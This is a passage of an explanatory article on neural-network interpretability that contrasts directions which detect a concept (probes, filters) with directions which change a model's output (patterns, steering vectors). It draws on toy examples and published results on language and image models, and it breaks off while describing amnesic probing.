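# Concept Bases That Describe a Neural Network and Concept Bases That Can Change Its Output

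## Concepts as directions in a network, and how they are read and written

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. The difficulty is that a network works in unlabelled numbers. When a language model answers a question in French, it computes a list of several thousand numbers for every piece of text at every intermediate step, and no entry in any list bears the tag "French". Many interpretability methods translate such a list into terms people understand: how much it has to do with French, say, or with cooking. A set of directions or coordinates with human meanings attached is a concept basis. (The name is loose, since the directions need not form a basis in the strict sense of linear algebra.)

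Some concept bases can only be used to read which concepts are present in a network's activations. Others also let a researcher turn a concept such as "French" up or down, convert the result back into activations, put those into the running network and observe the output. This difference matters for AI safety because a monitor has to detect deception, while a safeguard that works inside the network has to change it, and a method can be good at detecting deception but bad at changing it.

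### From text to activations to output probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position by itself. Each block adds its output to the vector. The running total is the residual stream, which Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define as the token's embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including a given layer. An activation, written x, is the vector at one layer for one position. In Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model with 24 layers, x has 2,048 entries.

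After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Each token y has an "unembedding" vector γ(y) of its own, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard rule:

Pr(next token is y) ∝ exp(x · γ(y))

The dot product x · γ(y) multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when they point the same way. Dividing by the total over all tokens makes the probabilities sum to one. The odds of "bonjour" against "hello" therefore depend on x only through x · (γ(bonjour) − γ(hello)), and adding a vector d to x multiplies those odds by exp(d · (γ(bonjour) − γ(hello))). If d is perpendicular to that difference, the odds don't change, however long d is. No formula this simple holds earlier in the network, because the later layers still act on the change.

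### The idea that a concept is a direction

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network stores concepts as directions in the space of activations. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the idealised version as a sum, x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where x is the activation, each vᵢ is a unit vector for a feature, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation would score high along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak" at once. There may be more features than the vector has entries. If most of the aᵢ are zero and the feature vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, x · vᵢ still approximately recovers aᵢ. In this ideal case, the same vector v_French can be used to read the concept, by taking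 its dot product with x, and to write it, by adding a multiple of it to x.

Real networks partly fit this picture. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form is false, since researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak form has plenty of support, though whether a concept appears linear can depend on how one defines it. For example, in a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers told white stones from black with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but told "my stone" from "your stone" with 99%.

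The survey's examples of concepts with linear evidence include the step from English to French in LLaMA-2 7B. The theory behind that case contains two separate claims, that a linear classifier can measure the concept and that adding a vector can change it. The two agree under a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors. But Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer, while most reading and editing of concepts happens in the middle of the network.

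### Three maps, with French as the example

An encoder, z = f(x), turns an activation x from a middle layer into concept values, one of which is the value for "French". After someone edits that value to get z′, a decoder, x′ = g(z′), turns the edited values back into an activation. The downstream computation, meaning all the remaining layers, then turns x′ into output probabilities. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) uses this encoder and decoder form to evaluate several methods on one benchmark.

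A probe is the simplest encoder. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the example of a probe for French, in which the log-odds that the output language is French are a linear function of the activation x, w · x + b, with weights w learned from labelled examples. The probe reduces thousands of numbers to one, and that number does not determine how to map back to an activation. Infinitely many vectors u satisfy w · u = 1, and adding any of them to x raises the probe's output by exactly one, but they may have entirely different effects on the rest of the network. People often add w itself, but training the probe does not justify that choice.

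A sparse autoencoder (SAE) comes with both maps. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual equations:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, training keeps most entries of z at zero, and z has many more entries than x. The autoencoder is trained without language labels, so Deng and colleagues identified French features afterwards, by looking for entries of z whose average on French text was far higher than their average on nine other languages.

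The reconstruction x̂ never exactly equals x, so a careful edit adds the error back. The procedure in *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) encodes x as z, shifts z to z′, decodes z′, and adds x − g(z), the part of x the autoencoder missed. With a linear decoder, this simplifies to x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z). Whether or not the decoder is linear, the edit adds a vector to the activation, and the decoder determines which vector.

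The three most common experiments each use part of this setup. Probing fits an encoder and checks its predictions on new examples. Steering adds a chosen vector to x and runs the rest of the network, often without an encoder. Ablation removes the concept's component from x, for example by x′ = x − (x · d)d for a unit vector d, and runs the rest of the network to see what gets worse.

### Descriptive, causally usable, causally used

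A basis is descriptive if researchers have shown only that its values predict or summarise what activations contain. It is causally usable if editing a concept's value changes the output as expected from the concept's name. A concept is causally used if the network relies on it when nobody intervenes.

An edit changes the output "in the way the name predicts" if the network then behaves as it would if the named concept applied. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, gives the example of a probe for the height of a red mug. Steering succeeds if writing in a greater height makes the robot move as though the mug were higher. Similarly, an edit for French should make the network write the fluent, relevant French it would have written had the situation called for it, not merely use fewer English words. Neuroscientists and philosophers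 use "usable" differently. In *Use and usability* (2026), Baker, Lange and colleagues apply it to information in a format that later stages could easily read, and the standard test is linear decodability. A good probe is enough to show usability in this sense, but causal usability requires an edit that works.

An invented network whose activation has only three numbers, a, b and c, shows how a direction can have one of these properties without another. The log-odds of a French reply are 6a + 6c − 3, so changing b does not affect the chance of a French reply. That chance is 5% on English text and 96% on French text.

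| Number | Value in English text | Value in French text | Chance of French after setting it to 1 in English text | Chance of French after setting it to 0 in French text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 95% | 5% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 5% | 96% |
| c | 0 | 0.01 | 95% | 95% |

A probe could tell the languages apart perfectly from any one of these numbers, so all of them are descriptive, but only a is also both usable and used. Editing b does not change the output. Editing c works as well as editing a, but only because the edit is a hundred times larger than anything French text produces. At its natural size, c hardly affects the output, and removing it changes almost nothing.

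Measurements on real models show the same gaps. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a test of steering between languages, uses 70 questions in each of 32 languages and scores a method on whether the replies are in the target language and still answer the question. It reports that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identify the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward. Steering with a probe's weights scored 89.7 out of 100 for French but only 9.0 for Greek. For French, the difference between the average activations of the two languages, which is not optimised for classification, scored 96.4. The linear discriminant, another direction fitted to separate French from other languages, scored 23.3. It was fitted on far less data than the mean difference (100,000 tokens per language against 10 million), which may explain some of its deficit.

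Steering through a sparse autoencoder, which has a decoder, did not close the gap. It scored 64.6 for French and averaged 42.3 over the 32 languages, half the mean difference's average of 84.5. A decoder guarantees that an edited value has a corresponding activation, but the value's label may still be wrong, or the later layers may not respond to the change as the label suggests.

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model itself uses a direction that can change its output. Working with Chinese, English and Spanish, Srivastav extracted a single direction separating two languages and applied it to Qwen 3.5-2B. On Chinese prompts, the model normally wrote 89% Chinese characters. Pushing the activation towards English at layer 18 reduced that to 0.3%, while a random vector of equal size, in a stronger test at the same layer, left it at 87%. The direction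 can therefore change the output. But removing the language component in early and middle layers left the output close to its usual 89% Chinese. Removal had a large effect only at the last layer, where it cut the share to 18%. Srivastav takes the direction to be one effective part of a broader, possibly distributed representation of language.

The null results in the earlier layers do not prove that the network does not use the direction there, because later components can partly compensate for an ablation, by an amount that varies with the input (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*). For French, there is some positive evidence of use. When Deng and colleagues ablated the top French features in Gemma 2 2B, the model became worse at predicting French text, while its predictions of Japanese barely changed. In some layers, the ablation also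 made its predictions of Spanish noticeably worse, and there one of the two "French" features also ranked among the top two for Spanish. The model was relying on the ablated features, but the label "French" was too narrow for them in those layers.

Concepts also don't have to acquire these properties in a fixed order. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports tasks that an added vector can induce even though the answer doesn't show up under the logit lens, which applies the model's final output map to an intermediate activation. Descriptive results also depend on the quality of the texts used to obtain them. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a direction learned in one context fails in another: the direction may represent something that merely accompanied the concept in the training examples, or the network may encode the concept differently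 in the new context.

### Questions of cause, and an early name for the problem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses to match interpretability claims to evidence. An associational question is whether high values of z_French accompany French text. An interventional question is whether the model writes French more often when someone raises z_French over a set of prompts. A counterfactual question is whether a particular reply that came out in English would have been in French had z_French been higher. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. Probe accuracy is associational and supports the claim that a basis is descriptive. Causal usability and causal use are both claims about interventions, but testing causal use requires removing or swapping the values that occur naturally,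 because adding an arbitrary amount only shows what the network could respond to.

Several research groups had found that the best vector for predicting a network's behaviour differed from the best vector for steering it. Wattenberg and Viégas gave this an early name, the "predict/control discrepancy". It can arise because a probe picks up incidental correlations, but they also proposed a cause in the network itself. Suppose a layer adds to each token's vector a copy of the previous token's vector, transformed by A. "Toxic" then has two directions, v for the current word and Av for the previous one. A probe trained on the last word of a prompt, which may be a harmless "the", could learn Av alone and predict well. The toxicity of the next word might depend on both directions in unequal amounts, so the best correction would subtract some of each. Wattenberg and Viégas call the analysis speculative.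 If it holds, a learned dictionary of features would list toxicity more than once, and finding the right mixture would require experiments on the output.

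## Why the best direction for detecting a concept may be the wrong one for changing it

Wattenberg and Viégas attributed the predict/control discrepancy to the way a network copies information between tokens. It also arises in a much simpler setting, without attention or later layers, when two concepts overlap in the same few numbers.

### Two concepts in two numbers

Suppose a network writes two concepts into an activation by adding multiples of two fixed vectors:

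x = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + noise

Here c₁ and c₂ are the strengths of the concepts, and a₁ and a₂ are their writing directions. Raising c₁ by one, with everything else unchanged, moves the activation x by a₁. A reading direction for c₁ is a vector w whose dot product with x gives c₁. Leaving out the noise, w · x = c₁(w · a₁) + c₂(w · a₂), so w must satisfy w · a₁ = 1 and w · a₂ = 0. The second condition makes w perpendicular to the other concept's writing direction, so w can point along a₁ only if a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular.

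Suppose a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1), so x = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ = (c₁ + c₂, c₂). The dot product of x with u = (0, 1) is c₂, and its dot product with w = (1, −1) is exactly c₁. If the rest of the network outputs u · x, the output is c₂, and c₁ has no influence on it.

Someone who wants to raise c₁ might add its reader, w, which changes the activation to (c₁ + c₂ + 1, c₂ − 1). This raises c₁, the difference of the two numbers, by 2, but it also lowers c₂, the second number, and the output by 1. An experimenter who saw the output change would wrongly conclude that the network relies on concept 1. Adding a₁ instead raises c₁ by 1 and leaves the output unchanged.

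The −1 in the second entry of w cancels c₂ when we use w to detect the concept, but it also lowers c₂ when we add w to the activation, since w = 2a₁ − a₂ in terms of the writing directions. Greater detection accuracy would not prevent this side effect, because w already makes no errors.

### From a reader to a writing direction

Neuroscientists encountered this problem in brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with the same numbers, in which one channel records a brain signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives both equally large weights even though the second contains no brain signal. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could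 remove the wrong tissue. In another of the paper's examples, the best classifier gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, because this cancels noise and raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues call the reading direction a filter and the writing direction a pattern, and they give a formula for getting from one to the other. For a single filter w it is

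pattern = Cov(x) w / (wᵀ Cov(x) w)

where Cov(x) is the matrix of covariances between the entries of the activation. The numerator is the covariance of each entry with the filter's output w · x, and the denominator is the variance of that output. In other words, the formula regresses every entry of x on what the filter reads. If c₁ and c₂ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, Cov(x) in the two-number example has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Then Cov(x) w = (1, 0), the denominator is 1, and the formula returns a₁.

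The formula that converts a filter into a pattern returns a vector for any filter and any data. That vector is the true writing direction only if everything else in the activation is uncorrelated with the filter's output. Haufe and colleagues make this a condition of their theorem and warn that a pattern is only as correct as the decomposition of the data behind it. Filter and pattern point the same way when the entries of x are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but the channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

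For a filter fitted by ordinary least squares, Cov(x) w equals the covariance between x and the label, so the pattern can be computed without the filter. With a yes/no label, this covariance is proportional to the difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. This may partly explain why, in CLaS-Bench, the mean difference steered Llama towards French so much better than the linear discriminant, which is a filter. It can't be the full explanation, because a probe's weights are also a filter and did almost as well as the mean difference.

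### Concepts that occur together

Now suppose c₁ and c₂ have a correlation of 0.5. This could happen if c₁ stood for French, c₂ stood for cooking, and the French texts in the sample were more often about food. The reader w is still exact, but Cov(x) now has rows (3, 1.5) and (1.5, 1), so Cov(x) w = (1.5, 0.5). The denominator is still 1, so the pattern is now a₁ + 0.5a₂.

The difference in means goes wrong in the same way. If c₁ is either +1 or −1, then c₂ averages 0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other, and the means differ by 2a₁ + a₂ = (3, 1), which is the same direction. With each vector scaled to raise c₁ by exactly 1, the side effects are:

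| Vector added | Entries | Change in c₁ | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the reader, w/2 | (0.5, −0.5) | +1 | −0.5 |
| True writing direction, a₁ | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| Pattern or mean difference at correlation 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | +1 | +0.5 |

The vector (1.5, 0.5) correctly describes the data, because activations with more French do contain more cooking on average. But it is as far off as the reader, in the opposite direction, when used as an edit meant to change only the language.

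One fix is to include the other concept in the calculation. The general formula of Haufe and colleagues takes several filters as the columns of a matrix W and gives their patterns as Cov(x) W Cov(Wᵀx)⁻¹. With both w and u in W, it returns a₁ and a₂ exactly, even at a correlation of 0.5. However, this requires someone to have thought of cooking and found a filter for it, and a language model represents far more concepts than anyone has labelled. Another fix is to compare matched inputs that differ only in the concept of interest. Their activations then differ by a multiple of a₁, whatever the correlation in the wider data.

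*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* takes a weaker precaution when it applies the transformation to magnetic recordings of brain activity. It interprets only the absolute values of a pattern, because correlations between sources can affect the sign. Taking absolute values wouldn't help here, because both entries of the faulty pattern are positive and the mistake is in their size.

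### Direction pairs in image classifiers

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction to concept activation vectors, which represent a concept in an image network as a direction, usually the weights of a linear classifier. They replaced those weights with the pattern, which for yes/no labels is the difference in means. To find the true direction, they altered images, for example by adding timestamps to some melanoma photographs, and compared each image's activations with and without the change. Across three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the pattern was closer to the true direction, but the classifier's weights better separated the altered images from the unaltered ones.

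The choice of vector affects a common test of whether a network is sensitive to a concept, which takes the dot product of the output's gradient and the concept vector. In the two-number example, the gradient is u. The true sensitivity is u · a₁ = 0, but the filter w gives u · w = −1. Pahde and colleagues built a similar toy classifier that ignores a concept by design. The pattern gave a sensitivity of zero however they rotated the distracting signal, while the filter's result changed with the rotation.

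Pahde and colleagues also tried to make trained networks stop using the timestamps as a shortcut, by fine-tuning with a penalty on sensitivity along the concept vector. In VGG16, the share of the prediction that an attribution method assigned to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% when the concept vector was the pattern, but only to between 54% and 60% with various classifier weights (filters). Results on other networks were less clear. In ResNet-18 the share hardly moved (30% to 28%), and although accuracy on images with timestamps rose from 54% to 73%, accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%. Pahde and colleagues still recommend filters for detecting a concept.

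Patterns do not solve the problem of correlated concepts. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives the example of "beard" and "necktie" in a dataset of celebrity photographs. Both occur mostly in pictures of men, so their concept vectors are similar, and steering with one can also add the other. The paper proposes making the vectors closer to perpendicular while keeping each one faithful to its concept. This reduced the side effects in the paper's tests, but it assumes that the network writes different concepts in perpendicular directions. In the two-number example, the true writing directions are 45 degrees apart, so making them perpendicular would introduce an error.

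Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn a reader and a writing direction together for each concept, without concept labels. They call the reader a "decoding direction", because it decodes the concept from the activation, and the writing direction an "encoding direction". These terms are reversed in a sparse autoencoder, where the encoder reads and the decoder writes. A "decoding direction" in this literature therefore corresponds to a row of the autoencoder's W_enc, and an "encoding direction" to a column of W_dec.

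The method groups image patches by the direction of their activations and fits a linear detector to each group. A penalty keeps each detector perpendicular to the other concepts' writing directions, which is the condition w · a₂ = 0 again. Training also aims to find detectors and writing directions for which moving an activation onto every detector's decision boundary makes the network's prediction uncertain.

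Doumanoglou and colleagues compute the writing directions with the covariance formula, but only over patches that contain the concept. A patch that shows a car rarely shows a tree, so over all patches the two concepts are negatively correlated and the formula mixes some "not tree" into "car". In a synthetic test with three concepts and known strengths, restricting the patches recovered the true directions, while using all of them did not do so reliably. The restriction works when the correlation comes from which concepts are present, but not when c₂ rises steadily with c₁. In that case, selecting patches with a high c₁ leaves the slope unchanged, and the pattern stays at (1.5, 0.5).

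Calculating how much a concept in one patch contributed to a class requires both directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues multiply the dot product of the class's weight vector and the writing direction by the amount of the concept in the patch, measured with the reading direction relative to a neutral baseline. In the two-number example, the dot product is u · a₁ = 0, so the calculation correctly assigns concept 1 no contribution, however strongly it is present.

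The evidence from real networks is more mixed. In one check, images were altered to increase a detector's output, and the direction in which the activations moved was recorded. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that movement. This is far better than chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but it leaves room for large side effects, since the faulty reader w has a cosine of 0.71 with a₁. Cleaner concepts also did not always have more influence. In ResNet-18, the learned detectors had an average precision of about 0.82, against 0.26 for principal components (the directions of greatest variance), yet the network's predictions responded less to the learned writing directions than to the principal components. In VGG16, the predictions responded more to the learned writing directions.

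### The same split at the output of a language model

At the last layer of a language model, we can see which directions the network itself reads. The odds of "queen" against "king" depend on the activation only through its dot product with the difference between two unembedding vectors, γ(queen) − γ(king). In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) assume that such differences point the same way for every male/female pair of words. This shared direction, r, is the concept's unembedding direction. It measures gender and, unlike a trained probe, contains nothing about topics that merely accompany gender in the training text.

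Changing gender requires an embedding direction s, found by comparing contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Park, Choe and Veitch prove that s · r > 0 and that s is perpendicular to the unembedding direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as English versus French. In the example, a₁ met the same two conditions, with w · a₁ = 1 and u · a₁ = 0. Adding s therefore changes the odds of "queen" against "king" but not the odds of "roi" against "king".

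Pairs of contexts that differ in only one concept are hard to find, so the paper derives s from r. Ordinary angles are no guide here. If one multiplies every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix T and every activation by the inverse transpose of T, all the output probabilities stay the same, but the angles between unembedding vectors change. Training therefore doesn't determine those angles. (*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a general point of this: the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.) Park, Choe and Veitch instead define a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles under which freely varying concepts are perpendicular. Their version is

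⟨r, r′⟩ = rᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ r′, which gives s = Cov(γ)⁻¹ r

with the covariance taken over all tokens in the vocabulary, each counted once.

Like the formula of Haufe and colleagues, this one multiplies a reader by a matrix to get a writing direction, and it also depends on an absence of correlation, but across the vocabulary rather than across texts. French texts may be disproportionately about men, even though the fact that a randomly chosen *word* is French is a poor guide to its gender. In the two-number example, if the unembedding vectors are mixtures of w and u in uncorrelated amounts with variance 1, then Cov(γ)⁻¹ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by w gives a₁, whether or not c₁ and c₂ are correlated in the texts. To get this formula, Park, Choe and Veitch set the theory's free parameters, one per dimension, all to 1, without a principle for doing so.

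"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2 7B. For all but one (the relation of a thing to its part), the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the paper's new inner product. After "Long live the", adding more and more of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. In a set of similar contexts, adding this vector hardly changed the odds of "King" against "king".

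### Later results against this geometry

The near-perpendicularity of gender and language may be weak evidence that the inner product captures their independence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. The steering results do not depend on this evidence.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tried to use the geometry to carry a concept's direction from one language to another and got a negative result. They rotated one language's vectors onto the other's, either directly or after rescaling both sets with the unembedding covariance. As a control, they repeated the rescaling with fake covariance matrices that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, which kept the amount of stretching but randomized its directions. Over 17 models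 and four language pairs, rescaling with the real covariance beat direct rotation 50.3% of the time, and rescaling with the fake matrices beat it 51.0% of the time (p = 0.95). The real covariance's specific directions therefore added nothing measurable, and win rates near 50% suggest that the rescaling itself added very little. This counts against the geometry as a general map of meaning shared between languages, but it doesn't test whether s is a good steering vector within one model.

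They also found that concept directions taken from activations lay mostly in directions where the unembedding vectors vary little, while differences between unembedding vectors lay in high-variance directions. This fits the 2023 theory rather well. The formula s = Cov(γ)⁻¹ r would produce such a split, because the inverse covariance shrinks the high-variance components of r and enlarges the low-variance ones.

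Park, Choe and Veitch later criticised part of their 2023 approach in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), written with Todd Nief. They object that an edit can keep the odds between a few chosen words constant and still change those words' probabilities, by moving probability to words outside the comparison. They also call the common practice of adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch", because the weights are for measuring activations and are not themselves a change in one. Adding the weights is the shortest change that reaches a given probe reading (in the two-number example, w/2 has length 0.71 and a₁ has length 1), but a short change to the activation can still alter the output a lot.

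Their alternative, dual steering, looks for the activation that reaches the desired probe reading while changing the whole distribution over next tokens as little as possible. It proceeds in small steps Δx that solve

Cov(γ | x) Δx = εβ

where β is the probe's weight vector and ε sets the step size. This is the 2023 formula with one change: the covariance weights each token by its current probability, so the writing direction depends on the context and shifts as the edit proceeds. When the model is almost certain of the next token, the covariance is nearly zero in most directions and the equation may have no solution, so in practice they add a small constant to its diagonal.

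One example used a probe for third-person verbs to steer Gemma-3-4B as it continued a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". Adding the probe's weights moved much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". It also preserved unrelated probabilities better across the other concepts tested, including English to French. Ordinary steering did much better when the added vector was the difference between mean activations instead of the probe's weights, as expected from the distinction between filters and patterns.

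The guarantee behind dual steering assumes that the probe measures only the concept. If the probe for French also partly detects cooking, the smallest change that produces the desired probe output may still change the subject of the text to food.

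## What probes and concept vectors show, and what removal adds

A probe that partly detects cooking can still identify French very accurately if French and cooking also go together in the test texts. Researchers therefore compare a probe's accuracy with controls. They also remove the information the probe found and check whether the network gets worse at its task. Much of this work dates from 2017 to 2022 and used now-obsolete models such as ELMo and BERT, but researchers still apply the same tests to newer models.

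### What a probe's accuracy measures

Training a linear probe on one layer's activations changes the probe's weights but not the network's. The probe's accuracy on new texts measures how well a linear rule can predict the label from those activations for texts of that kind.

A probe's accuracy should be compared with the score from always guessing the most common label. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained probes on BERT, a 2018 model that predicts hidden words from their context. Their probes reached 93.5% on named entities (people, places and so on) and 92.3% on coarse parts of speech. Always guessing the most common label would score 86.1% on named entities and 31.8% on parts of speech.

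A flexible probe with enough training examples can also reach high accuracy by memorising the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

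A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its extra tenth of a point on the real task may come only from its greater capacity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the identity of a word is easier to read from the first.

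*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are a poor imitation of linguistic tasks because their ideal solution is pure memorisation. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for judging probes on accuracy and complexity together, because a researcher can game either one alone.

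A more recent paper, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), uses a control designed for a specific shortcut. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when inserted into a run without such reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control. Their probability of ranking a random success above a random failure was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

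A probe for French that actually detects cooking would still be selective, because random labels have no relation to either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property being probed for.

Activations can encode a property that the network does not need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks could still tell past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of mixed-tense sentences and 50% for chance.

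Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the same comparison gave 63.1% and 63.8%, so the networks still encoded some information about tense whether or not they needed it. In an artificial task about the first letters of two strings, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe detected the inserted letter far more often than chance, though less well in networks with smaller activation vectors.

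### Concept activation vectors and the causal concept effect

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), connects a probe to the network's output. To test whether an image classifier's "zebra" output depends on stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The unit vector v perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary is the concept activation vector. For a given zebra picture, the sensitivity to stripes is the directional derivative

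S = ∇h · v

where h is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activation. S is the rate at which the score rises as the activation moves a tiny distance along v. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one of their tests, images carried a written caption, such as "cab", and each network relied on either the caption or the object. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reports that people given TCAV scores could almost always tell which of the two a network relied on, but only 52% could when given maps of the important pixels.

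The score has two weaknesses. The vector v comes from a probe's weights, so it can also reflect other features that appear alongside stripes in the example pictures. The score also counts only the sign of S, so it reaches its maximum of 1 if every picture has a positive sensitivity, even a negligible one.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, compared TCAV with a direct measurement. They define the causal concept effect as

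CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

where f is the classifier's output and do(C = 1) means putting the concept into the image while leaving everything else alone. Without the "do", the formula gives the ordinary difference in output between images that happen to contain the concept and images that happen not to.

In their simplest test, networks learned to tell horizontal from vertical bars, and the concept was the bar's colour. In one training set 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The trained network gave the same answer when Goyal and colleagues changed only the colour, so the causal effect was zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0. They repeated the comparison with other proportions, and with bathroom and shower scenes into which they had pasted an object:

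| Images | Share with the concept in each class | Causal concept effect | Ordinary difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, colour | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, colour | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably distorted the TCAV scores. Counting signs may also have contributed. The columns also measure different things, so a TCAV score of 0.76 does not overestimate an effect in the way that 0.21 does.

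Researchers can measure the causal effect exactly only if they control how the images are generated. They lack that control over ordinary photographs, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. On the most biased set of bars, this method estimated the effect at 0.59, close to the true 0.58. A variant that starts from a given image and generates a counterpart in the other colour estimated it at only 0.30. Even an exact value shows only that the network responds to the concept in its input. Finding the direction in the activations that carries the concept requires an intervention inside the network.

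### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues delete a property from BERT's activations and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting words. They use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which begins by training an ordinary linear probe for the property. If the probe has a single weight vector, INLP then removes the component along that vector from every activation, which makes the probe useless. A new probe trained on the altered activations may still find the property along another direction, so INLP removes that direction too. It stops when a new probe's accuracy is no more than about one point above that of always guessing the most common label.

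Removing many directions would damage a model whatever they encoded, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions as a control. They counted a property as used only if removing it did more harm than removing the random directions. The table gives their results for activations from BERT's last layer, with the words visible to the model. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

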